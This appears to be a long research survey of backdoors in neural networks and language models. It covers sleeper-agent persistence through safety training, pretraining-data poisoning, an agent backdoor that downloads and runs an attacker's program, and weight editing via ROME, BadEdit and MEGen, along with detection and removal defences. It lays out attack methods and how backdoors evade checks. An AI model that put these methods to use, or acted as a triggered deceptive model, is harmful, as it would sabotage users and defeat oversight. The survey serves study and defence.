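In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had studied only persistence, not how an attacker would get a backdoor into a model. They planted the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, then applied standard safety training to see what would remain. One kind of model wrote deliberately flawed code when its prompt contained the trigger and was otherwise helpful and harmless.

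The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that backdoor behaviour can persist through supervised fine-tuning on good answers, RLHF, and adversarial training. The first two results are consistent with what Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had found in image networks, where fine-tuning may leave a backdoor intact if the trigger never appears in the fine-tuning data.

Developers try to solve this problem with adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, this sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. Yang and colleagues had deliberately trained a model to ignore incomplete triggers, and adversarial training may do the same by accident when the search finds inputs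 that only resemble the trigger. The model then passes more safety tests, but the full trigger still works.

According to Souly and colleagues' summary of the results, backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. Other research, including Rando and Tramèr's, does not show such a clear pattern.

One objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that a backdoor researchers train into a model on purpose may not resemble deception the model learns during ordinary training. The model might store learned deception differently, and safety training might remove it more or less easily. The paper's central claim is only that safety training may fail to remove such a backdoor if a model has one, which avoids part of the objection. The experiments cannot show how likely a model is to become deceptive without an attacker. The objection matters much less for data poisoning, where an attacker also plants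 the backdoor deliberately.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker would ever get access between pretraining and safety training. Poisoned web data enters earlier, during pretraining, and the model may learn it less thoroughly.

### Backdoors that begin in pretraining

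Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison, and then turned them into chatbots with clean demonstrations and DPO. The attacker wrote the poison as imitation conversations but did not know what format the developer would use for real ones. The researchers set a low bar for persistence, counting any attack that left the finished chatbot behaving measurably differently from one trained without poison.

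Three of the four attacks persisted through safety training. The first used a trigger that made the chatbots respond with gibberish to as many as 100% of prompts, while their answers without the trigger looked normal. The second used a trigger that made them repeat the text they had been given, which could expose a company's private instructions. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this attack extracted more text than a hand-written request did from a clean model. The third used no trigger and made the models favour one product over another or accept a false statement, such as that California is larger than Texas.

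The fourth attack, a jailbreak, failed. Chatbots given its trigger were not consistently less safe than clean ones, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that their backdoors persisted. The trigger did often make the answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had completed only about 5% of a full OLMo run, had too little training to write a sensible answer to a harmful request. Another possible reason is that safety training deals directly with harmful requests but does not train chatbots to avoid writing gibberish in response to a strange string.

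"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" also tested the gibberish attack at lower poisoning rates. The attack clearly persisted through safety training when 0.001% of the pretraining data, or a million tokens, was poisoned, but not at 0.0001%. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not show whether the attack depends on the percentage of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues later tested the two separately.

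### An agent that runs the attacker's program

A backdoored model that can run commands on somebody's computer could do far more damage than one that only produces gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether poisoned web text could plant a backdoor in such an agent. The target behaviour was to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so the same backdoor could serve different purposes later.

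The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of the text. They then trained the models only on clean data, using demonstrations, DPO for safety and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

The experiments compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Users at that company might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not have to act after the agent was deployed.

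The abstract gives an ASR of roughly 92% for the largest model. This counts a prompt as a success if the agent issues the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues also report how often a single attempt succeeds:

| Model | File path, at least 1 of 32 | File path, single attempt | Rare string, at least 1 of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
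| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

A single such request to the largest model therefore has about a 51% chance of producing the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues defend the higher figure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker does not care which user is affected, but the single-attempt rate is more comparable to the ASRs of most earlier attacks.

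Some prompts are also much more vulnerable than others. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of them would produce the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

Clean models never issued the command, even with a trigger present, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts when there was no trigger. The backdoor did not make the agents noticeably worse, though even the clean agents were weak. On ordinary command-line tasks, the largest poisoned models gave the exact reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for a clean model.

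Clean post-training did little to remove the backdoor. With the file-path trigger in the largest model, the attack succeeded at least once on 92.0% of prompts after the demonstrations, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before the demonstrations, this rate averaged only 30.2% because the model did not yet know the conversation format. A developer who tested the model right after pretraining might therefore have underestimated the problem.

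The way the poison was written made the biggest difference. Imitation conversations like those Zhang and colleagues used gave a figure of only 3.2% for the file-path trigger in the largest model. The 92.7% came from ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the link between the trigger and the command as fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a response habit but does not correct something false the model has learned about what a situation requires. Such documents are also harder to filter because they do not look like conversations with an AI.

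Success rose with model size in every comparison that used this kind of document, but individual runs varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, success rates ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs that differed only in their random starting point. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable but acknowledge that they could not test this.

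The abstract also reports that the largest model's attack success rate stays positive at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The tests at lower rates used only the rare string, so this result comes from a different attack than the 92%. At 0.1%, the model in that series issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts. The figure fell to 0.8% at 0.01% and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. Each figure comes from a single run, and Hu and colleagues attribute the slight rise to noise. The backdoor persisted but was far less reliable than the gibberish that Souly and colleagues obtained from 250 documents. A near-constant number of documents may be enough for many behaviours, but the number probably depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

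### Looking for a backdoor inside the model

If developers cannot rely on safety training to remove a backdoor, they need a way to detect it. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic proposed examining the model's activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier that measures how far the activations point in a certain direction. Anthropic constructed this direction from a handful of questions, so the method did not require knowing the trigger.

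In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to use a direction of this kind to switch backdoors off. They built the direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post and pushed activations along it in 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. This worked no better than pushing them in random directions. No single push turned off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for it.

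Anthropic's probes may still detect backdoors despite this result, because a direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without causing it. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a defence that seems harmless on such a test may still make those answers worse.

Other researchers have tried to recover the trigger, as Neural Cleanse did for image classifiers. This is harder with a language model, which has no short list of classes to check and whose trigger may be an idea instead of a fixed string. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the defender already knows the bad behaviour and is looking for its trigger, such as a prompt that says the year is 2028. They looked for internal changes that produced the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. The method recovered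 triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reaches a similar conclusion from a benchmark that covers several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A warning may be enough for a user who can choose another model, but it is less useful to a company that has spent months training one and needs to know what to repair.

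A backdoor is easier to find if the defender has a clean earlier version of the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the model it came from, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors that researchers had planted as tests. The comparison suits backdoors that enter during fine-tuning. Poison from the web would already be in the pretrained model, so both versions might contain the backdoor.

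### Removing an unknown backdoor with a known one

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) propose a way to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger of their own, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors use the same internal mechanism, removing the second should weaken the first.

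To check whether backdoors do share a mechanism, they measured how a trigger changes the model's activations. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ for a prompt $x$, and $x_t$ the same prompt with trigger $t$. The average change over a set of prompts is

$$\Delta_\ell(t)=\operatorname{mean}_x\big[h_\ell(x_t)-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

They then used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the directions of these changes for pairs of triggers. All the triggers were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and still 0.6 to 0.8 between an inserted word and a writing style or sentence structure.

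This suggests a shared mechanism but does not prove one. Iwahana and colleagues point out that the triggers lead to similar answers, which could also make the activations similar. The removal results are therefore the more important evidence. In experiments with three model families, the method substantially reduced the ASR of the unknown backdoor while keeping the model useful, and it outperformed the existing defences they tested. People who train on untrusted data can use it, as can people who download a finished model.

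However, the defender must know what the attacker wants. A dummy backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests may have no effect on one that inserts flaws into code. The main experiments also used backdoors planted with 200 poisoned examples during fine-tuning, so they do not show whether the method would remove a false belief that a model learned from the web.

For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend having a separate system inspect each command, ask the user to confirm it, or run it isolated from anything important. This defence does not depend on detecting or removing the backdoor, because whatever the trigger is, the agent has to issue a command before it can do any damage.

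## From hand-edited weights to BadEdit, 2018–2024

An attacker who poisons training data has to wait for somebody else to train on it. An attacker who changes the weights of a finished model doesn't have to wait, and leaves no poisoned examples for a defender to find. Gu and colleagues scaled up some weights by hand in 2017, but only to strengthen a backdoor they had already planted with poisoned data. The first attempt to create a whole backdoor by changing weights needed many hours of computing and usually failed. By 2024, a method borrowed from research on how language models store facts could insert a backdoor in two minutes.

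### Random search, limited training and flipped bits

Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, compared their attack to a rootkit, software that an intruder leaves on a computer to keep secret access to it. In their scenario, the intruder has already broken into a computer that runs a face verification system. People show the system their face and state their name, and a network decides whether the two match. The intruder wants the network to mistake them for one particular user and to treat everyone else as before. The trigger is the intruder's own face, so they don't need to wear or carry anything.

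The attack is a random search. The attacker adds random numbers to a small share of the weights in one layer and tests the altered network on photographs. They keep the version that lets the intruder through most often without losing more than 1.5 points of accuracy, then repeat. The attacker does not need the original training data but does need thousands of faces to test each version.

Dumford and Scheirer tried 150 pairs of intruders and users on a standard 50-layer image network. For 38% of the pairs, they found a network that accepted the intruder more than 15% of the time. For 15% of the pairs, the rate was at least 40%, and a few networks reached 75%. Their search found no network above the 15% rate for 62% of the pairs, though they write that they are confident of finding working settings for any pair. A couple of hundred rounds of the search took 12 to 18 hours.

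They suggest that owners regularly compare the model file's hash with a known good one. An intruder who controls the operating system could defeat this check by having it read a saved copy of the original file.

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, replaced the random search with training, but limited how far each weight could move. Let $M$ be the original model with weights $\theta$, and $M'$ the altered one with weights $\theta'$. For an input $x$, trigger $T$ and target label $y_T$, the attack looks for weights that minimize

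$$\ell\big(M'(x+T),\,y_T\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(M'(x),\,M(x)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \max_i|\theta'_i-\theta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

The first term is small when triggered inputs get the target label, and the second is small when the altered model agrees with the original on ordinary inputs. Garg and colleagues wanted small weight changes because such changes could be mistaken for the rounding that occurs when a user stores a model at lower precision.

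| Classifier | Limit $\varepsilon$ | Clean accuracy | Triggered inputs given the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Original model | 79.96% | – |
| Film reviews | 0.001 | 79.60% | 52.05% |
| Film reviews | 0.01 | 75.77% | 92.48% |
| Film reviews | 0.1 | 78.87% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Original model | 93.27% | – |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.002 | 89.34% | 75.39% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.005 | 91.95% | 99.92% |

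The 52.05% in the second row does not indicate a successful attack, because Garg and colleagues also counted reviews that already belonged to the target class. Including those reviews barely distorts the figures near 100%.

Garg and colleagues' abstract describes the average relative change in the weights as very small for several applications. The change was 0.16% in the review classifier with a limit of 0.01, but about 7.5% in the photograph classifier with a limit of 0.005. The attack is still a form of retraining, because the attacker needs the original training data and adds a triggered copy of every example. The paper leaves attacks without the training data to future work.

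In *TBT* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan tried to change as few bits as possible. Their attacker alters the model while it is running. Earlier research had shown that someone can flip bits in a computer's memory by accessing certain data very frequently, a technique called row hammer. Rakin and colleagues assumed the attacker could do this and worked out which bits to flip. As in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, they computed a trigger that strongly activates a few chosen neurons, then adjusted the weights linking those neurons to the target class. Because the changes are in memory, an owner who checked the model before loading it would find nothing wrong.

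The abstract reports a 92% attack success rate after flipping only 84 of 88 million bits, and says that the network keeps its normal accuracy on ordinary images. The results for CIFAR-10 do not support both statements at once:

| Bits flipped | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | – |
| 84 | 82.28% | 91.93% |
| 413 | 89.09% | 93.23% |
| 803 | 89.23% | 95.62% |

With 84 flips, the network lost almost 10 points of accuracy. A less noticeable version of the attack needed about five times as many flips. On photographs of house numbers, a different network's accuracy fell from 99.56% to 73.87%, and the ASR was only 73.81%. Rakin and colleagues suggest checking the weights in memory for errors, but note that researchers had already used row hammer to get around common error-correction methods.

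### Wiring a backdoor by hand

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that defenders had prepared only for poisoning, even though a dishonest supplier can set every weight directly. Their attack does not train the network. They find neurons whose removal would barely affect accuracy, change the weights so that these neurons respond strongly to the trigger, and connect them layer by layer to the target label. For the more complex networks, they also adjust the trigger to suit the network.

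The attack success rate was at least 96% on handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 3 points. The attack took a few minutes on the simpler networks and an hour on the most complex one. It used 50 to 250 images to measure how the neurons respond. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time with 50 images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a similar result.

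Working by hand also let Hong and colleagues build backdoors that resist particular defences. To resist fine-pruning, they avoided neurons that are dormant on clean data. They also made the altered neurons just before the last layer inactive on clean inputs, which stops fine-tuning from changing the weights leading into them. After five rounds of fine-tuning, the ASR was still between 88% and 100%, but it was also still between 82% and 100% for the poisoned networks they used for comparison.

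After fine-pruning, the handcrafted backdoors still had an ASR of 81% to 96%. This was 9 to 27 points higher than the ASR of poisoned backdoors on house numbers, but 5 to 17 points lower on CIFAR-10. Most of the poisoned backdoors also survived, so the result is as much evidence of the limits of fine-pruning as of the benefits of handcrafting.

Whether the handcrafted networks evaded Neural Cleanse depended mostly on the size of the trigger. When the trigger covered about 18% of a digit image, Neural Cleanse flagged at most 10% of the networks, and the attack success rate stayed above 98%. Wang and colleagues had already reported this weakness against large triggers. With a 4-by-4-pixel trigger, evading detection required lowering the attack success rate by 46%.

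Hong and colleagues also conclude that no defence can prevent or detect every backdoor. They compare a network to a compiled program delivered by a contractor, in which a scanner can recognize known malicious code but no automatic tool can find every new backdoor. They argue that adversarial examples are more manageable because an attacker can change each pixel only slightly, while a supplier can set millions or billions of weights to any value. Their preferred remedy is a cryptographic proof from the supplier that it trained the network as agreed, though they accept that such proofs were not yet efficient.

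### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

The comparison with compiled programs is an analogy and may not carry over. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) replaced it with definitions and proofs in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

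A backdoor in their sense consists of a training procedure that produces the classifier and a key, and a second procedure that uses the key to alter any input slightly and change its label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. Undetectability is black-box if the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers, and white-box if the tester can also read every weight.

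The black-box theorem applies to any classifier. It assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Cryptographers can use these functions to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier, and when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the checker sets the label. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, and seeing other people's triggered inputs does not help them find new ones. But the construction does not hide the checker, so someone who examines the network may find it.

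The white-box theorem gives a much stronger guarantee for a narrow kind of network. One version covers classifiers built from random Fourier features:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here the trainer draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and keeps them fixed, and training sets only the weights $w_i$. The dishonest trainer draws the random numbers in a way that hides a secret direction but otherwise follows the procedure exactly. Adding the secret to an input shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. The sum then changes sign too, and the classifier gives the opposite label.

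A tester who could recognize these numbers as fake could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If these problems are as hard as assumed, even a tester with all the weights and training data cannot efficiently detect the backdoor, and spectral signatures would fail too. A second version, for another type of network with one hidden layer, relies on the assumed difficulty of a different problem.

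A practical weakness of this backdoor is that the same secret works on every input, so anyone who sees one triggered input can trigger the backdoor on any other.

The white-box proof does not cover ordinary deep networks, in which training adjusts all the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The theorems prove that, under the stated assumptions, some backdoors escape every efficient test, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Defenders can still detect cruder backdoors, including many that researchers had published by then.

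The fine-pruning paper left open whether an attacker could supply weights from which fine-tuning would never remove a backdoor. In another theorem, Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is possible. An attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer and keeping its size similar, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes it. The user would probably notice, because their fine-tuning would have no effect.

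They also analyse a defence that works without detecting the backdoor. The user adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the classifier's answers, which cancels the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. More noise gives more protection but less accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a backdoor that uses larger changes.

### How a language model looks up a fact

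While security researchers were adjusting weights in classifiers, others were trying to find out where a language model stores facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave it sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and ran each one in three ways:

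1. The model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers record its activations.
2. They add noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. They keep the noise but restore one recorded activation, to see how far it brings back the right answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring a single middle-layer activation at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. At that position, the feed-forward layers mattered much more than attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve stored facts about the subject, and attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

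They therefore treated part of a feed-forward layer, a matrix $W$, as a store of keys and values. The key $k$ is the list of numbers that reaches the matrix when the model has read the subject, and the value $Wk$ is the list that comes out, which helps determine what the model writes next. To change a fact, the editor finds the subject's key $k_*$ and a value $v_*$ that would make the model give the new answer. The editing method, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), then changes the matrix so that $k_*$ produces exactly $v_*$ and the other stored pairs change as little as possible:

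$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, summarizes the keys that the layer usually receives. The change is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column of numbers and one row, so all its rows are multiples of each other.

A harmless example with two-number keys shows how the update works. Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself as its value, and let $C$ be the identity too. The editor wants to reassign the key (1,0) to the value (0,1). Then $\Lambda=(0,1)-(1,0)=(-1,1)$, and

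$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit works, and the key (0,1) keeps its value because it doesn't overlap with the edited key, (1,0). The third key partly overlaps with the edited key, so its value also changes, by 0.6 times as much, which was not intended.

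ROME uses $C$ to steer such side effects away from common keys. If nearly all the keys reaching this layer were (0.6,0.8), the formula would leave that key's value almost unchanged. The side effect would then fall on (0,1), whose value would become roughly (0.75,0.25). With only two dimensions, the edit cannot protect both keys. A real layer has thousands of dimensions but also many more facts to protect.

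In tests on 10,000 question-and-answer facts, ROME's edits raised the share of intended answers from GPT-2 XL from 22.2% to 99.8%. Fine-tuning a single layer reached 99.6%, but only 47.2% when the questions were reworded. On a harder set of invented false statements, ROME's edits carried over to new wordings without affecting similar subjects, while the earlier methods failed at one or the other.

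ROME changes one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of facts and spreads the changes over several layers. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference is that ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT accepts small errors and minimizes their total, which lets it solve for many facts at once.

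Meng and colleagues used each method to edit 10,000 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After the MEMIT edits, the model gave the right answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, almost the same as the original 27.0%. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, these figures were 21.0% and 0.9%, so the accumulated side effects had severely damaged the model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT also did steadily more damage to neighbouring facts when it edited one fact after another, although ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits.

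### PoisonGPT: a false fact on a model hub

In 2023, the company Mithril Security used an altered model, PoisonGPT, to show that someone who can correct a fact in a model can also falsify one. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company used rank-one editing to make GPT-J state a chosen falsehood. The company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

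The benchmark result is unsurprising. If one question in a 10,000-question test concerns the altered fact, the edit can lower the score by at most 0.01 percentage points unless it has side effects. General benchmarks are therefore almost useless for detecting a single false fact, and a user would have to ask about that subject to notice it.

PoisonGPT has no separate trigger. The edited key is the subject of the false fact, so anyone who asks about that subject may get the false answer without the attacker adding anything to the input. This suits an attacker who wants to spread misinformation. But the attacker cannot choose which users see the falsehood, and an ordinary user who knows the subject may discover it. Like the slanted answers about Joe Biden, PoisonGPT is closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor in the strict sense.

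### Why a trigger needs many keys

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted knowledge editing to plant a backdoor with a trigger the attacker chooses. The attacker downloads an open model, edits it, and publishes it as a good general-purpose model. They know which tasks they want to attack, such as judging the sentiment of reviews, but do not need the original dataset. The attack has to work whether people use the model as it is or fine-tune it first.

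Editing a fact about the Space Needle takes only one key, because the subject is the same each time and produces similar numbers inside the model. A trigger, however, has to work in any text, and by the middle layers attention has mixed information from the surrounding words into the numbers at the trigger's position. The same trigger therefore produces a different key in every review. In the 2×2 example, the edit moved the overlapping key's value only 0.6 times as far as the edited key's. A backdoor built from one key could weaken in the same way when the trigger appears in unfamiliar text.

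Li and colleagues therefore insert the trigger into several example texts, take a key from each, and link these keys to the target output. They process the examples in small groups because conflicting information from many texts made the pattern harder for the model to learn.

The change that installs the backdoor can also affect clean reviews, because the text around the trigger is ordinary text from the attacked task. General statistics from Wikipedia protect the model's broad knowledge, but a handful of examples give little information about how it handles this task. Li and colleagues therefore compute a second change from clean copies of the same texts with their correct answers, and add it to the first to reinforce the right behaviour when the trigger is absent.

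### The cost of an edit

The main comparison is with full tuning, which updates every weight in the model using a dataset in which half the examples are poisoned. These are the figures for GPT-2 XL on a sentiment task:

| | BadEdit | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from the task | 15 | 67,349 |
| Time | 120 seconds | 7,780 seconds |
| Parameters changed | 31 million | 1.5 billion |
| Graphics memory | 10.4 GB | 60.0 GB |
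| ASR | 100% | 99.3% |
| Exact answers on an unrelated question-answering test | 44.3% | 31.6% |

The clean model scored 44.5% on the unrelated test. Editing lowered that score by almost nothing, while full tuning lowered it by about 13 points. On GPT-J, editing took 380 seconds and full tuning took 16,190.

BadEdit was about 65 times faster on GPT-2 XL, but most of that gain comes from using fewer examples. Li and colleagues also tried full tuning on smaller datasets. With 1,500 examples, full tuning reached an ASR of 97.4% after half an hour. With 15, it took 200 seconds, not much longer than BadEdit. But BadEdit produced a stronger backdoor from the same 15 examples, while full tuning reached an ASR of only 73.7% and still damaged the model's performance on the unrelated test.

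The figure of 15 examples also excludes the 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text used to compute the statistics that protect the model's existing knowledge. Li and colleagues took these statistics ready-made from the MEMIT project. An attacker can do the same, so the attack does need few resources, but somebody has to compute the statistics once for each new model.

BadEdit changes 31 million parameters, about 2% of GPT-2 XL. An earlier attack by Yang, Li and colleagues changed far fewer, only the embedding of a single word, but it was aimed at classifiers that give one label. BadEdit also works on models that write text. In one experiment, the trigger made the model give a false native language for a named person, and in another it made the model express dislike of whatever the user asked about.

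### After further training

Li and colleagues trained the edited models further on clean data. They used the full training set of the attacked task for reviews and news, and Alpaca's general instructions for opinions.

| Task and model | ASR before further training | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment, GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% |
| Review sentiment, GPT-J | 100% | 89.3% |
| News topic, GPT-2 XL | 99.95% | 99.9% |
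| News topic, GPT-J | 100% | 85.1% |
| Negative opinions, GPT-2 XL | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| Negative opinions, GPT-J | 96.9% | 84.4% |

BadEdit's backdoors clearly persisted, but the comparison with other attacks is less certain. After GPT-2 XL was fine-tuned on reviews, the attack success rate was 22.2% for full tuning and 4.8% for layerwise poisoning. Li and colleagues had given both methods only 15 examples, far fewer than their designers intended, and did not report persistence when the methods used the full dataset. Lack of data cannot fully explain the low rates, because layerwise poisoning had a success rate of 91.2% before the fine-tuning.

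Like Kurita and colleagues in 2020, they chose rare triggers partly so that clean training would not erase the backdoor. It is therefore unclear how much of the backdoor's persistence comes from the editing and how much from the trigger.

### Old models, exact labels and a rare word

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, so both were old when *BadEdit* appeared in March 2024. Without examples in its prompt, the clean GPT-2 XL classified only 57.8% of the reviews correctly, and the edited model scored exactly the same. This is weak evidence that the edit preserved accuracy, because the clean model did little better than guessing between the two classes. The test with a few worked examples in the prompt is more convincing, since the clean model scored 86.1% and the edited model matched it to the nearest tenth of a point.

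The clean GPT-2 XL never gave the target label to the triggered reviews in the main test, so the 100% attack success rate is due entirely to the backdoor, not to the model's poor accuracy.

Li and colleagues also edited newer models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, including Llama 2. Across four tasks, the attack success rate ranged from 91.6% to 100%, and clean accuracy fell by up to 3.2%. The larger models seemed to need more examples for a strong backdoor, but 15 were enough.

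Changing the answer labels weakened the backdoor in the edited models more than changing the prompt format did. For GPT-2 XL, the ASR on reviews fell only to 93.1% with a different prompt format, but to 61.5% when the user's prompt called the negative class "Bad" instead of "Negative". The edit had apparently linked the trigger more closely to a particular word than to the idea of a bad review, so the attacker has to guess which labels the user will choose.

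Editing may also leave a recognizable pattern in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how an investigator can use the rank-one form of a ROME update to identify the edited layer. BadEdit uses more keys, so its changes have a higher rank, but a few dozen keys can still produce only a low-rank change in a matrix with thousands of rows and columns. A user who had the original model could look for such a change by subtracting the original weights from the edited ones.

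The main experiments in *BadEdit* used a short, meaningless string of letters as the trigger, a step backwards from the sentence structures and writing styles that attackers had learned to use by 2021. Li and colleagues did not test ONION or a vocabulary check, two defences designed for such triggers. They did consider methods that search a dataset for poisoned examples, and correctly pointed out that these cannot catch an attacker who poisons no dataset.

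They tried two common English words as triggers. The attack success rate was between 86% and 92% with the best settings, but below 6% with less favourable ones. They suspected that a model has learned so many uses of a common word that linking it to one output is difficult. They expected that whole sentences and grammatical patterns might be even harder to use as triggers.

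## Edited backdoors in chat models and agents, 2024–2026

BadEdit worked best when the trigger was a meaningless string and the output was a single expected word. Chat models write whole answers and agents run commands, so later researchers tried to make edits that produced more varied behaviour. In November 2026, several groups had language models make the edits, and some groups also tested whether a defender could find the changes.

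### Harmful remarks in ordinary answers

In *MEGen*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) edited the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 so that, when triggered, it would do what the user asked but also include a harmful statement. In one example, the model was asked to summarize a news story about a former baseball player. It began with a plausible summary, then called him dangerous and wrote that he should be arrested.

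According to the paper, the edit needs fewer than 30 examples and takes under 500 seconds. In its main results, the slowest edit used 30 examples and took 243 seconds, and the fastest used five and took 37 seconds. The attack success rate (ASR) for sentiment, news topics and summaries was between 91.6% and 100% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Using more editing examples did not reliably raise the ASR. On questions about facts, it was about 94% with five to 20 examples but 62.8% with 30.

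These rates may be slightly too high. Qiu and colleagues searched each answer for keywords, had GPT-4 check the apparent failures, and then read the remaining failures themselves. They did not recheck the apparent successes, so the extra checks could only raise the rates.

MEGen replaces BadEdit's odd string with an ordinary word chosen to fit the user's instruction. On sentiment data, the average perplexity of the triggered text was 36.8, compared with 51.0 for BadEdit. The model produced the harmful content without the trigger at most 1.4% of the time. However, the trigger is chosen for one wording of the instruction. Qiu and colleagues tested 100 wordings and reported an average ASR of 99.2% for sentiment and 94.5% for news, but they chose a new trigger and planted a new backdoor for each wording. The attack is therefore easy to repeat, but the test does not show that one backdoor would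 work with all 100 wordings.

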